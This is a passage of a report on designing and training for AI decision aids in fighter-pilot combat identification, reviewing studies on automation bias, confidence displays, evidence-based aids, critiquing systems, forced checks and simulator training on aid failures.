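Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether telling people the reliability of such an aid would improve how they used it. The researchers calculated how ready each person should have been to shoot, given the aid's reliability and how serious each type of error was, and compared that with how often the person shot enemies and friends. According to Bryant, participants had difficulty estimating the reliability themselves, but trusted and relied on the aid appropriately once they were told.

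Suppose a target that gives "no reply" is an enemy 80% of the time with one aid and 67% of the time with another. The odds that the target is an enemy are then 4 to 1 with the first aid and 2 to 1 with the second, so a soldier using the second should require visual evidence twice as strong before shooting. A soldier who treats both aids alike relies too little on the first or too much on the second.

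In a later experiment in the same project, participants became better at telling enemies from friends when a graphic dimmed and broke up as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both the identification and its reliability than when the display showed them separately. A fighter display could fade the "hostile" symbol itself, but designers would have to ensure that pilots did not overlook a faint symbol for a real enemy.

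These results suggest that an overall reliability figure is better than none, and McGuirl and Sarter's suggest that a figure for the current situation is better still. But a confidence display can make people less careful. Gardony and colleagues showed 36 active-duty US soldiers an approaching figure in virtual reality. The soldiers had to judge from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy, and took 3.3 seconds on average. They saw either a plain box around the figure or a box with a threat estimate, shown as a bar or ten dots.

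The estimates made little difference to the overall error rate. But among distant figures with unmistakable camouflage, about 18% of the soldiers' "enemy" calls were wrong with the plain box, compared with 33% with the dots and 39% with the bar. The analysis included only 29 soldiers, so these percentages are imprecise and the true increase could be much smaller. Still, the soldiers seem to have lost some of their usual caution about calling someone an enemy when the figure was hard to see, as targets always are for a pilot beyond visual range.

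The format also affects speed. Endsley and Kiris (1993), in *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, gave 45 Air Force pilots and 45 students three options for each of ten air combat scenarios and six driving scenarios. A simulated expert system (software that recommends actions using rules) showed each group its confidence in one of four ways or not at all.

| Confidence shown as | Mean decision time, both tasks and all participants |
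|---|---|
| High, medium or low | 10.0 seconds |
| Rank (1, 2 or 3) | 12.3 seconds |
| Nothing | 12.9 seconds |
| Bar | 14.0 seconds |
| Percentage | 14.7 seconds |

None of the formats led people to choose better. The pilots alone were not significantly faster or slower with any format than with none, but there were only about nine pilots per format. The students account for much of the difference in the table. Endsley and Kiris cite a 1990 experiment by Selcon in which probabilities sped up decisions only when one option was clearly the most probable. When the probabilities were close, people took longer than without them.

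Verbal confidence labels are quick to read, but "high" could cover both 82% and 95%, which are on opposite sides of a 90% firing threshold. Designers could avoid this by starting "high" at the threshold the operation's orders require. Pilots may turn percentages into categories anyway, as participants did under the 80% rule in Scielzo and Lin's F-16 simulator.

### A confidence display for dogfights

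Taylor's team at SoarTech adapted McGuirl and Sarter's idea to an AI that flies a dogfight while the pilot does other tasks. In virtual reality, the pilot's helmet display showed the AI's estimated chance of winning. A pointer showed whether the AI classified its position as offensive, neutral or defensive, and which way that was changing. A symbol warned of upcoming hard turns.

Pilots found the pointer useful, and some wanted it to appear only when the AI was on the defensive. That agrees with Okamura and Yamada's advice to show such cues only when the user's trust needs correcting. In their 2020 experiment, each of four kinds of cue improved trust calibration compared with no cue.

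The AI reassessed the fight several times a second, faster than a person could follow, so the team concluded that the display had to smooth out the changes. But a display that averages over several seconds will be late to show a sudden drop in confidence. Taylor's early findings come from pilots' comments and do not establish whether the display led pilots to take control at better moments.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

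Even an accurate confidence percentage directs attention to one answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that decision aids should often present evidence for and against each option the person is considering, instead of recommending anything. They might also help narrow the list. Miller calls this "evaluative AI".

The argument rests partly on research showing that experts make decisions by using intuition to pick out a few likely explanations, then looking for evidence for or against each one. A recommendation can interrupt this process by fixing their attention on one explanation, and a conventional justification makes that worse by presenting only the evidence for that explanation.

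Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 members of the public, who estimated whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of them. The evidence consisted of features such as the house's age, each with a weight:

weight = log [P(feature, if the answer is right) / P(feature, if it is wrong)]

A positive weight supports the answer, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero does neither.

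| What participants saw | Agreed with a wrong AI | Disagreed with a right AI | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 17.9 minutes |
| The same evidence, with the answer hidden | 54% | 41% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53% | 24% | 18.1 minutes |

Showing evidence for every price greatly reduced agreement with wrong answers but slightly increased disagreement with right ones. Hiding the answer without showing the alternatives was much less useful, probably because participants could not tell what the evidence supported.

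If following wrong advice loses 100 units and rejecting right advice loses 10, as assumed earlier, these rates would favor showing all the evidence when the aid is wrong more than about 3% of the time. That figure is only a guide, because people might behave differently with an aid that was usually right. The figure also assumes that everyone who rejects a wrong answer picks the right one, which is harder with three options than with two.

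The experiment did not measure anchoring directly, because participants who never saw the AI's answer could still agree with it by making the same mistake. A direct test would show one group a label and another a list of alternatives, then give both groups the same contrary evidence and measure how far each group's estimate moved.

A list of alternatives also does not protect against misleading evidence. For one house, all the evidence favored a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the correct answer was high. A good decoy would present a pilot with the same problem.

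The extra evidence did not significantly increase the time participants took, but they spent about a minute and a half on each house and had no deadline. Miller recommends the approach for infrequent decisions when there is time to explore the options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that the approach takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a version for skin cancer images, but a doctor making a diagnosis usually has far more time than a pilot in combat.

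In Le and colleagues' model, people select an answer to see the evidence for it. Requiring that step could be a mistake in a cockpit. Endsley and Kiris cite a 1986 flight simulation in which the effort of requesting advice lowered overall mission performance, while advice that appeared automatically raised it. A fighter display would probably have to select and show two or three likely identifications automatically.

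### The same contact shown three ways

Suppose an aid can display the same evidence about a contact in three ways. The contact has not replied to IFF or attacked anyone, and the pilot needs a 90% probability to fire.

If the aid shows only the label "Hostile," the pilot cannot tell whether its estimate is above or below 90%. A pilot who takes the label at face value fires too early.

If the display reads "Hostile 82%", the pilot can see that the evidence is insufficient but not what further evidence would settle the identification. The obvious next step is to send another identification friend or foe (IFF) interrogation. If no reply comes, the pilot may count the silence as further evidence that the aircraft is an enemy and fire.

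A display might show "Hostile 82%, friendly with failed transponder 15%, other 3%." The main alternative to a hostile aircraft is then a friendly one that cannot answer a transponder query. Either aircraft is equally likely to leave another query unanswered, so a second silence wouldn't help the pilot tell them apart. The pilot needs a source that doesn't depend on the transponder, such as the controller.

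The next table assumes that the aid has not already used the controller's information. It also assumes that the controller would report a friendly aircraft nearby in 80% of cases where the contact was a friend with a failed transponder, and in 5% of other cases.

| | Hostile | Friendly, failed transponder | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first displayed | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| After another IFF question with no reply | 82% | 15% | 3% |
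| After the controller reports no friendly aircraft nearby | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| After the controller reports a friendly aircraft nearby | 25% | 74% | 1% |

The full line takes a little over two seconds to read at four words a second, far less than a ten-second radio exchange with the controller. One piece of evidence for each of the two main identifications, such as "engine signature fits enemy fighter" and "flying a friendly return route", would add another two or three seconds.

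The 3% for "other" is the least trustworthy figure, because the aid may have had few or no examples to estimate it from. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues that software should convey ignorance to the user as well as uncertainty. When the contact resembles nothing in the training data, "unfamiliar signal" would mislead the user less than a precise small percentage.

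If the contact fires a missile, the pilot no longer has time to weigh the contact's identity and may not need to, because the rules of engagement allow self-defense. The display should then replace the list of possible identifications with the missile warning.

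## Keeping the pilot's judgment independent of the AI's

Even a list of alternative identifications comes from the AI. An air force that wants a real second opinion needs the pilot's judgment to be independent of the AI's. This means the pilot should be no more likely to misidentify a friendly aircraft when the AI has misidentified it than when the AI has identified it correctly. An independent pilot will still agree with a good AI most of the time, because both are usually right.

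If a shot requires both to call the contact hostile, the chance of firing on a friendly aircraft is:

P(both wrong) = P(AI wrong) × P(pilot wrong, given that the AI is wrong)

Suppose the AI misidentifies 2% of friendly aircraft as hostile and the pilot, working alone, misidentifies 5%. If their errors are independent, both misidentify the same friendly aircraft 0.1% of the time. If the pilot instead accepts 80% of the AI's wrong calls, that figure rises to 1.6%, so requiring the pilot's agreement removes only a fifth of the AI's errors.

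Independence also has a drawback. If the AI recognizes 95% of real threats and the pilot independently recognizes 90%, both recognize only 85.5%. The table compares this with the AI deciding alone, and with a deferential pilot who accepts 80% of the AI's wrong calls and 98% of its right ones.

| Who must call the contact hostile | Shots at 10,000 friendly aircraft | Shots at 10,000 threats |
|---|---|---|
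| AI alone | 200 | 9,500 |
| AI and deferential pilot | 160 | 9,310 |
| AI and independent pilot | 10 | 8,550 |

If shooting a friend is nine times as bad as letting an enemy go, as assumed earlier, the independent pilot gives the best result when fewer than about 64% of contacts are hostile. Above that share, the lost shots at enemies outweigh the friendly aircraft saved.

### What makes the pilot repeat the AI's errors

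Seeing the AI's answer first can make a pilot's judgment less independent. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to route flights around storms on a computer map. Ten pilots sketched their own routes while the computer worked out fuel and arrival times. Ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits they had set on turbulence and rain. The other ten saw a suggested route as soon as each problem appeared.

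In the first problem, all 30 pilots went north of the storm. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the one it offered, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose that one, and six stayed farther away. Four sketchers, but none of the other 20 pilots, worked out routes on both sides of the storm. Sketchers had to plan one leg at a time, so they looked closely at the point where the short route turned toward the storm, and some asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

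In the third problem, the computer suggested a route between two severe storm cells because it treated the forecast as certain. Four of the ten pilots who automatically received this suggestion chose it, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a route and one of the ten sketchers. With groups this small, these differences could be due to chance. Nine of the ten who automatically received the suggestion also worked out a different kind of route in detail. Several of them rejected a better western route because of turbulence late in the flight, then fell back on the computer's route without examining it as critically. Layton and colleagues therefore thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation. A fighter pilot could likewise find fault with every alternative to "hostile" and then accept that label without testing it.

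The suggestions were also useful. In the second problem, four of the sketchers chose a southern route that took about eight minutes longer, and three sketchers never looked at the winds that made it slower.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a similar influence among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved their overall performance, but wrong advice overturned a correct judgment at a rate of about 7%. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. Time pressure increased the AI's influence, but the expert's own estimate still counted for slightly more. Giving a good, independent adviser about half the weight is reasonable, but the final answer was then no longer a separate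 check on the AI.

Pilots can also lose independence by using the same sensors as the AI, even if they never see its answer. The sketcher who chose the route between the storm cells had seen no suggestion from the computer, but he planned the start of the flight from the same forecast that had misled it, although the current weather was on another display. Over Iraq in 1994, a missing IFF reply could have misled a decision aid and the F-15 pilots in the same way.

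Some contacts are also harder for both the pilot and the AI to identify. Suppose 10% of friendly aircraft have a failed transponder. The AI misidentifies 11% of these and 1% of the others, which averages 2%. The pilot misidentifies 32% of these and 2% of the others, which averages 5%. Even if neither influences the other, both are wrong about 0.37% of friendly aircraft, nearly four times the 0.1% that multiplying the averages gives. A test team therefore has to give the pilot and the AI the same contacts and count the ones both get wrong, rather than multiply their separate error rates.

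### Judging before the AI answers

The most direct way to keep the pilot's judgment independent is to have the pilot mark a contact as hostile, friendly or unknown before the AI's label appears. The West Point cadets, who rarely followed wrong advice, also made their own judgments before seeing the advice.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) compared showing people an AI's recommendation before they decided with showing it afterward. In the second experiment, 316 people solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicine to imaginary aliens. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first were faster but followed more of the wrong recommendations. The researchers did not find this difference without time pressure. The order seems to matter most when people are hurried, which is also when a pilot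 has the least time for the extra step of deciding first.

Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation may lead pilots to reject good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch, whether or not the AI was right. The odds of switching were 42% lower, apparently for each extra point on a five-point confidence scale, so a one-point increase would lower a 50% chance of switching to 37%. Everyone had answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the analysis cannot show that answering first made them less likely to switch.

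*First Impressions* (2026) varied whether people read AI summaries of product reviews before or after the reviews themselves. The summaries influenced people most when they came first. People who read the reviews first often did not change their opinion at all. Sticking to a first opinion in this way would help a pilot when the AI is wrong but would be dangerous when it is right.

A pilot who disagrees with the AI therefore needs another source to consult, such as the controller, rather than a rule that the pilot or the AI always prevails. Pilots also need the option of answering "unknown", because a guess made without evidence, like the random refusals in the earlier example, is as likely to stop a right shot as a wrong one.

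### An aid that checks the pilot's choice

An aid can examine the pilot's answer instead of giving its own. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defense research center, defines a critiquing system as software that critiques a user's partial or final solution to a given problem. It considers such systems suitable for users who are unwilling to give up the decision, which may describe many fighter pilots.

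The evidence comes mainly from medicine. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020) compared two aids for identifying antibodies in patients' blood. In a preliminary study with 32 medical technologists, one aid completed parts of the analysis on request, while the other critiqued the technologists' work as they did it. The first aid led to 29% more errors. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, also by Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, reported another experiment, in which technologists with a critiquing aid made significantly fewer misdiagnoses than those with no aid.

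Laboratory technologists have far more time than pilots, but the approach can also work quickly. *Critiquing* (1996), a dissertation on emergency medicine, describes TraumaTIQ, a program that evaluates a physician's plan for an injured patient and is meant to point out errors before the physician acts. It can respond even when it has only partial information.

In a fighter, the pilot would select a target, and the aid would show a warning only if its evidence conflicted with the choice. The warning might read "Friendly reply received". Using the earlier figures, and assuming the aid's errors are independent of the pilot's, it would warn against 98% of mistaken attacks and only 5% of correct ones, so most correct shots would not be delayed.

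The aid prevents a mistake only if the pilot heeds its objection. If the pilot overrules 30% of the objections to attacks on friendly aircraft, the share of friendly aircraft the pilot fires on rises from 0.1% to about 1.6%, as high as for the pilot who accepted 80% of the AI's wrong calls. The lead F-15 pilot in 1994 dismissed a friendly IFF reply as an anomaly and might have dismissed an objection based on it too. An objection should therefore cite evidence the pilot can check and stay on the display until the pilot has dealt with it.

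A pilot could also start choosing targets carelessly, expecting the aid to catch any mistakes. The pilot would then take the absence of a warning as approval, even if the aid only lacked the data to check. The display should distinguish "no conflict found" from "not enough data to check".

### Showing the situation without a command

An aid can also describe the situation and leave the choice of action to the pilot. In the icing experiment described earlier, wrong commands did more harm than wrong status information. Sarter and Schroeder's *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* also reports that wrong advice was particularly harmful when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

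Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) reported that the aid was right 70% of the time. They concluded that a command may be better for an urgent problem such as a stall, even if it is sometimes wrong, and that a status display may be better when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences.

Under this rule, an aid should command a turn away from a missile but not a shot at a contact beyond visual range. But urgency and severity can conflict, because an urgent shot may shoot down a friendly aircraft. The rules of engagement have to specify before the flight which takes priority.

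A status display leaves the choice of response to the pilot, but the aid still makes the diagnosis. An aid that reports "ice on the tail" has already diagnosed the problem. Similarly, if it labels a contact "hostile", it has already identified the contact, and the pilot is left to decide only whether to fire. If the pilot is to identify the contact independently, the display should show the separate readings, such as the IFF result and the radar signature, before any label that combines them.

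### Forcing a pause or a check

Designers can also make people stop before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 members of the public. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

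| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Click, judge first or wait | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | | 49% |

The forced checks helped, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI to mislead them. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so their study gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a single click.

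Across all the questions, participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forced checks and 56% without. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that forced checks lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the questions the AI got right, which offset most of the gain on the questions it got wrong. An air force might still accept that tradeoff if following a wrong identification is much worse than rejecting a right one.

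On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forced checks significantly helped only people who enjoy demanding mental work. Participants trusted and liked the system less in the conditions where they were better at resisting its errors. Pilots might therefore press a confirmation button by habit or ask the squadron to remove it. A check that requires a specific answer, such as the time of the last IFF reply, would be harder to pass without looking.

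### Three seconds, thirty seconds and three minutes

Nobody has compared these four designs in air combat. The table shows estimates of which would fit in the time available, based on the earlier figures of four words a second for reading and ten seconds for a radio exchange.

| Design | Three seconds | Thirty seconds | Three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot judges first | Only if the pilot has already judged this contact | Possible with one button press, if the evidence is on the display | Practical for each important contact |
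| Aid checks the pilot's choice | A warning of two or three words | Time to read an objection and call the controller once | Time to resolve most objections |
| Status display | Time to read a few words but not to weigh them | Practical if it shows only a few readings | Practical, with details on request |
| Forced pause or check | Too slow | One short check, but not a 30-second wait | Practical before the pilot commits |

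A three-second decision is typically about survival, for example when a missile warning sounds at close range. The pilot has no time for a second opinion and should usually follow the command.

Thirty seconds is closer to the length of the final approach to firing range. An aid that checks the pilot's choice probably suits this case best, because it takes extra time only when it finds a conflict. Having the pilot judge before seeing the AI's recommendation adds a little time to every contact, including the easy ones.

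In the earlier example, the pilot has three minutes between committing at 50 miles and meeting the other aircraft. If the pilot starts when committing, all four designs are possible, though not for every contact in a large formation.

### Deciding before the engagement

The main objection is that delay can be fatal. During a 30-second wait, two aircraft flying head-on at 500 knots each get more than eight miles closer. Requiring agreement also means the pilot doesn't fire at 14.5% of real threats, any one of which could kill the pilot.

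For defensive turns, the objection is right, and the rule should be reversed so that the pilot turns if either the pilot or the AI detects a threat. At the same illustrative rates, the two together would catch 99.5% of threats and react to 6.9% of harmless contacts. An unnecessary turn may lose the pilot a shot, but it doesn't kill friendly aircrew. Independence is useful here too, because it lets the pilot catch some threats that the AI misses.

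For shots, the best reply is that pilots can do much of the judging earlier. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) gives this some support. In its experiment, 32 professional airline pilots chose alternate airports in simulated emergencies. One aid recommended up to three airports once the emergency began. Another made no recommendations but pointed out problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. A third gave these hints during normal flight and added recommendations in the emergency.

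Pilots who received the hints thought more about factors outside the system, and those who received hints followed by recommendations decided faster. Zhang later argued in a thesis that recommendations can help but should come toward the end of the decision. These pilots were not in combat, but the result suggests that preparation can save time in an emergency.

Commanders and pilots could set the conditions for a shot before takeoff. For example, they might allow the AI to recommend firing only if the contact is outside the friendly return routes, has not answered an encrypted IFF interrogation, and has been declared hostile by a controller. The pilot could confirm the controller's call while the contact was still 50 miles away. When the AI recommended firing, the pilot would then need to check only whether anything had changed.

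Checking an AI recommendation against a list of conditions keeps the pilot's judgment independent only if the pilot confirms at least one condition from a source the AI has not used. If the software checks every condition, the pilot is still relying on the AI's judgment. Pilots also need to understand the conditions well enough to notice when they don't fit the situation. In 2003, a Patriot crew approved a shot at a friendly jet under classification criteria broad enough to include it.

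An early judgment can also become outdated. Two aircraft may cross on the radar, leaving the pilot's "hostile" label on the wrong one, or a friendly flight may return early by another route. The display should show when the pilot made each judgment and prompt the pilot for a new one after events like these.

If a contact first appears 15 miles ahead, the two aircraft could meet in 54 seconds, and the pilot has no earlier judgment to rely on. The conditions for firing set before takeoff still apply, so the pilot can turn away at once but must hold fire until the contact satisfies those conditions or attacks. A pilot who holds fire may be killed, and commanders have to weigh that risk when they write the conditions.

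## Training pilots on AI failures

Pilots who must check an AI's recommendation in half a minute need to practice doing so beforehand, and some of that practice can include wrong recommendations. In experiments, people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked it more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it could fail. But the benefit was limited to the kind of failure they had experienced, and the participants were students rather than pilots.

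### Meeting a failure compared with hearing about it

The experiments took place at the Berlin Institute of Technology, where engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The system ran by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor failed. An aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had two smaller tasks.

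In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested an automated aid with 88 students who had first learned to diagnose faults without it. All the students were told that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check it, according to *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier account of the same experiment. The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half of the students. It then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

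| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Students who had met a wrong diagnosis and followed the final one | Students who had only heard the warning and followed the final one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| 20 | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Both | 2 of 44 (5%) | 9 of 44 (20%) |

Students who encountered a failure did better overall, but almost all of the difference came from those who had seen only five correct diagnoses. Among those who had seen 20, the difference was a single student. The protection may wear off, although groups of 22 are too small to establish this.

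Early failure seems to have had a more lasting effect on how thoroughly the students checked. Over the 20 correct diagnoses, those who had experienced an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. The gap did not narrow significantly, even though their trust in the aid slowly recovered. There was also no detectable increase in the time they took to decide, which matters for a pilot who has only seconds.

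The early failure may also have worked partly because it led participants to expect that the experimenters had planned more. Pilots expect surprises in a simulator too, and may check less carefully on a routine patrol.

Looking at the evidence did not always stop students from following a wrong diagnosis. Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. In another experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who caught a wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it did not slow down. Instructors therefore have to ask pilots what the evidence showed, as well as whether they looked at it.

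Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review concluded that training does not prevent automation bias. These results are compatible with that conclusion if training reduces the bias without eliminating it. Two of the 44 students who had encountered an automation failure still followed the last wrong diagnosis.

Instruction can also help if it is specific. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that teaching people simple features of an aid's algorithm substantially improved their performance with it. A general warning to be careful gives pilots much less usable information.

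### Missed faults and wrong diagnoses

An aid can fail by staying silent or by giving wrong advice, and practice with one kind of failure does not seem to prepare people for the other. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) warned 23 students that the aid could fail. For about half, it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. 80% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice the missed fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid later missed another fault, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to notice in time. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one real miss as the second had from training.

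The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Both groups had already experienced misses, but this had not made them careful about diagnoses. The students who caught the error had checked an average of 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, while those who followed it had checked 49%.

Earlier work by the same laboratory exposed students to wrong diagnoses during training instead. Bahner and colleagues report that this made students check diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them look at the readings more often while the aid was silent. Manzey and colleagues report that about 21% of participants in that work followed a wrong diagnosis. Rates in these similar experiments range from 21% to 74%, so they cannot predict how often a pilot would follow a wrong recommendation.

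A pilot who has practiced only with missed threats might therefore keep scanning the radar but still accept a "hostile" label on a friendly aircraft. An advantage of this narrow effect is that the pilot keeps trusting the functions that work. The experiments compared an alarm with a diagnosis, so they do not show whether a pilot who has seen jamming cause a wrong identification would also catch one caused by a decoy.

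### The Army's retraining effort after 2003

The US Army had to consider how to train people for the failures of an automated aid after Patriot shot down two friendly jets. Its board of inquiry called on the service to rethink how much expertise Patriot operators needed. The Defense Science Board recommended training them on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) warn in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that adding the 2003 failures to the training scenarios would not be enough. Crews would learn those failures as another routine, and the next war would bring different ones. They want crews to treat each staged failure as an example of a wider class, and to avoid either trusting the system blindly or mistrusting it completely.

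They also compared how long people trained before they could do the job.

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer in charge of engagements | About 8 months |
| US enlisted assistant | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer in charge of engagements | At least 31 months, including time in a unit |
| US air traffic controller for flights between airports | 28 to 40 months |

The US Patriot figures are estimates from conversations with experts. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that the longer programs are the right length, and the comparison does not measure how well their graduates catch a computer's mistakes. Fighter pilots already train for years, so the advice about surprises is more relevant to them than the advice about training time.

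The Army put some of the recommendations into practice. *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment* (Hawley, 2008) describes a three-year effort to implement and evaluate selected changes from a set that covered both training and command and control. In 2006, Hawley and colleagues had named three obstacles to developing adaptable crews: too little training time before people moved to other jobs, the branch's traditional training practices, and trainees' motivation. Hawley still reported errors from later tests, so the Army seems not to have fully overcome these obstacles.

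Simulator training could also help with the kind of software faults that Ding emphasizes, if instructors told the developers about every failure that confused pilots.

### A simulator syllabus

The syllabus below applies these findings to a fighter's identification aid. No experiment has tested it as a whole, so the last column separates evidence from inference.

| Step | What pilots do | Evidence or inference |
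|---|---|---|
| 1. Work without the aid | Identify contacts from the separate sensor readings until they pass a test | The students in Berlin did this first. That pilots need to is an inference |
| 2. Study its weak points | Learn how accurate the aid is in each condition, and why it fails | Evidence supports teaching simple features of an algorithm, but not with pilots |
| 3. Meet each kind of failure | Face a missed threat, a friend labeled hostile, an enemy labeled friendly and a bad maneuver | Evidence shows that practice helps with the kind of failure people met. This choice of failures is an inference |
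| 4. Meet failures unannounced | Fly some missions with failures and some without | Inference |
| 5. Meet a new kind of failure | Face one that instructors have held back | Inference, and a test of whether the training carries over |
| 6. Repeat | Return after several months, or sooner if the software changes | Inference, because the effects in Berlin were measured over hours |

In step 3, the instructor should stop the simulator as soon as the pilot accepts or rejects the wrong advice. The pilot then says what the aid advised, what evidence they checked, and what that evidence showed. Manzey and colleagues used similar questions to identify students who had looked at the evidence without registering it. In step 4, the instructor should reveal the failures only in the debrief, because a combat mission does not stop when the aid is wrong.

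The debrief should compare the pilot's account with an eye-tracking recording, because the pilot's memory may be wrong. A pilot who never looked at the contrary evidence needs practice in scanning the display. One who looked at it without registering it could practice reading it aloud, and one who discounted it needs to discuss how much weight it deserved. Hawley and colleagues stress this kind of close coaching and argue that crews learn little from simply fighting through a scenario.

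### Scoring over-reliance and under-reliance separately

Suppose two pilots each receive 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. As before, following a wrong recommendation loses 100 units and rejecting a right one loses 10.

| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Rejected right advice | 2 of 90 | 7 of 90 |
| Total errors | 8 | 8 |
| Total loss | 620 units | 170 units |

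Both pilots made the right choice 92% of the time, but the first relies on the aid too much and the second slightly too little, so they need different coaching. A single score would not show this difference.

Instructors should count following wrong advice as over-reliance only when the pilot had contrary evidence and time to use it. They should also record when a pilot missed a threat that the aid had not flagged, or responded too late to an accurate missile warning. With only ten wrong recommendations, the scores are better for coaching than for grading, because a pilot who follows one of the ten could have a true rate of following wrong advice anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

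### How many failures to stage

Pilots may encounter real failures too rarely to learn from them. Slides published by the US National Academies in 2021 describe "black swan" failures that a typical user never encounters. If an aid fails once in 1,000 recommendations and a pilot receives 300 a year, the pilot has about a 74% chance of seeing no failure that year.

But staging too many failures can teach pilots to distrust a good aid. In the earlier example, the aid was wrong 2% of the time, and a check was justified if the loss from the delay was no more than about 1.1 units. If the aid is wrong 10% of the time in the simulator and the pilot comes to expect that rate, the limit rises to about 7.5 units. The pilot would then spend far too long on checks in combat.

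A simulator that copied the real 2% failure rate would produce only four failures in 200 recommendations, too few to practice each kind more than once. A reasonable compromise is to stage failures in about 10% of recommendations during failure missions, tell pilots that this rate is deliberately high, and fly other missions at the real rate. The 10% figure is a judgment, but there is some evidence for an upper limit. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid that is right less than 70–75% of the time can be worse than none. Pilots would be right to ignore such an aid in the simulator, but they might carry the habit into the aircraft.

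Early errors lowered trust for whole missions in Scielzo and Lin's simulator, so instructors should not always present failures first. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes earlier research in which people who thought automation either works perfectly or not at all lost more trust than others after an error. Instructors could ask pilots about this belief before training and show those who hold it more of the aid's successes after each failure.

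### When an update changes the failures

Pilots learn the weaknesses of one version of the software. Suppose engineers replay 1,000 recorded contacts through an old model and a new one. The old model misidentifies 50 and the new one 30. The new model corrects 40 of the old errors but misidentifies 20 contacts that the old one got right, so two-thirds of its errors are new. Pilots trained on the old model may keep rejecting advice that is now right, and have no practice with the new errors.

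Experience alone may not correct this quickly. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people received immediate feedback on their performance with an aid whose reliability changed. The aid's initial reliability affected their trust, but their trust did not follow the later changes. The experiment did not involve software updates, so applying its findings to updates is an inference.

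A squadron could replay the same recorded contacts after each update and give pilots a short list of what had changed. If the new errors form a pattern, pilots could practice on a few examples in the simulator before flying with the new version. This would be difficult with a model like the one Lockheed Martin retrained within minutes for the next flight. Commanders would have to choose between delaying a useful update and sending pilots up with an aid whose weaknesses they have not trained for. Habits that do not depend on the version, such as asking the controller before firing, would then matter most.

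### Training for uncrewed wingmen

Squadrons may already practice dealing with failures of uncrewed wingmen in unpublicized exercises. The US Air Force's general AI course probably can't replace that practice.

In *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies* (2026), Major James Hurley, an F-15 instructor pilot in a test squadron, argues that operators should train with tactical AI systems to understand both their engineering and the results they produce. Hurley also wants planners to state exactly what a drone may do. For example, it might supply sensor data to help identify a contact, while a person keeps the authority to declare the contact hostile and clear the shot.

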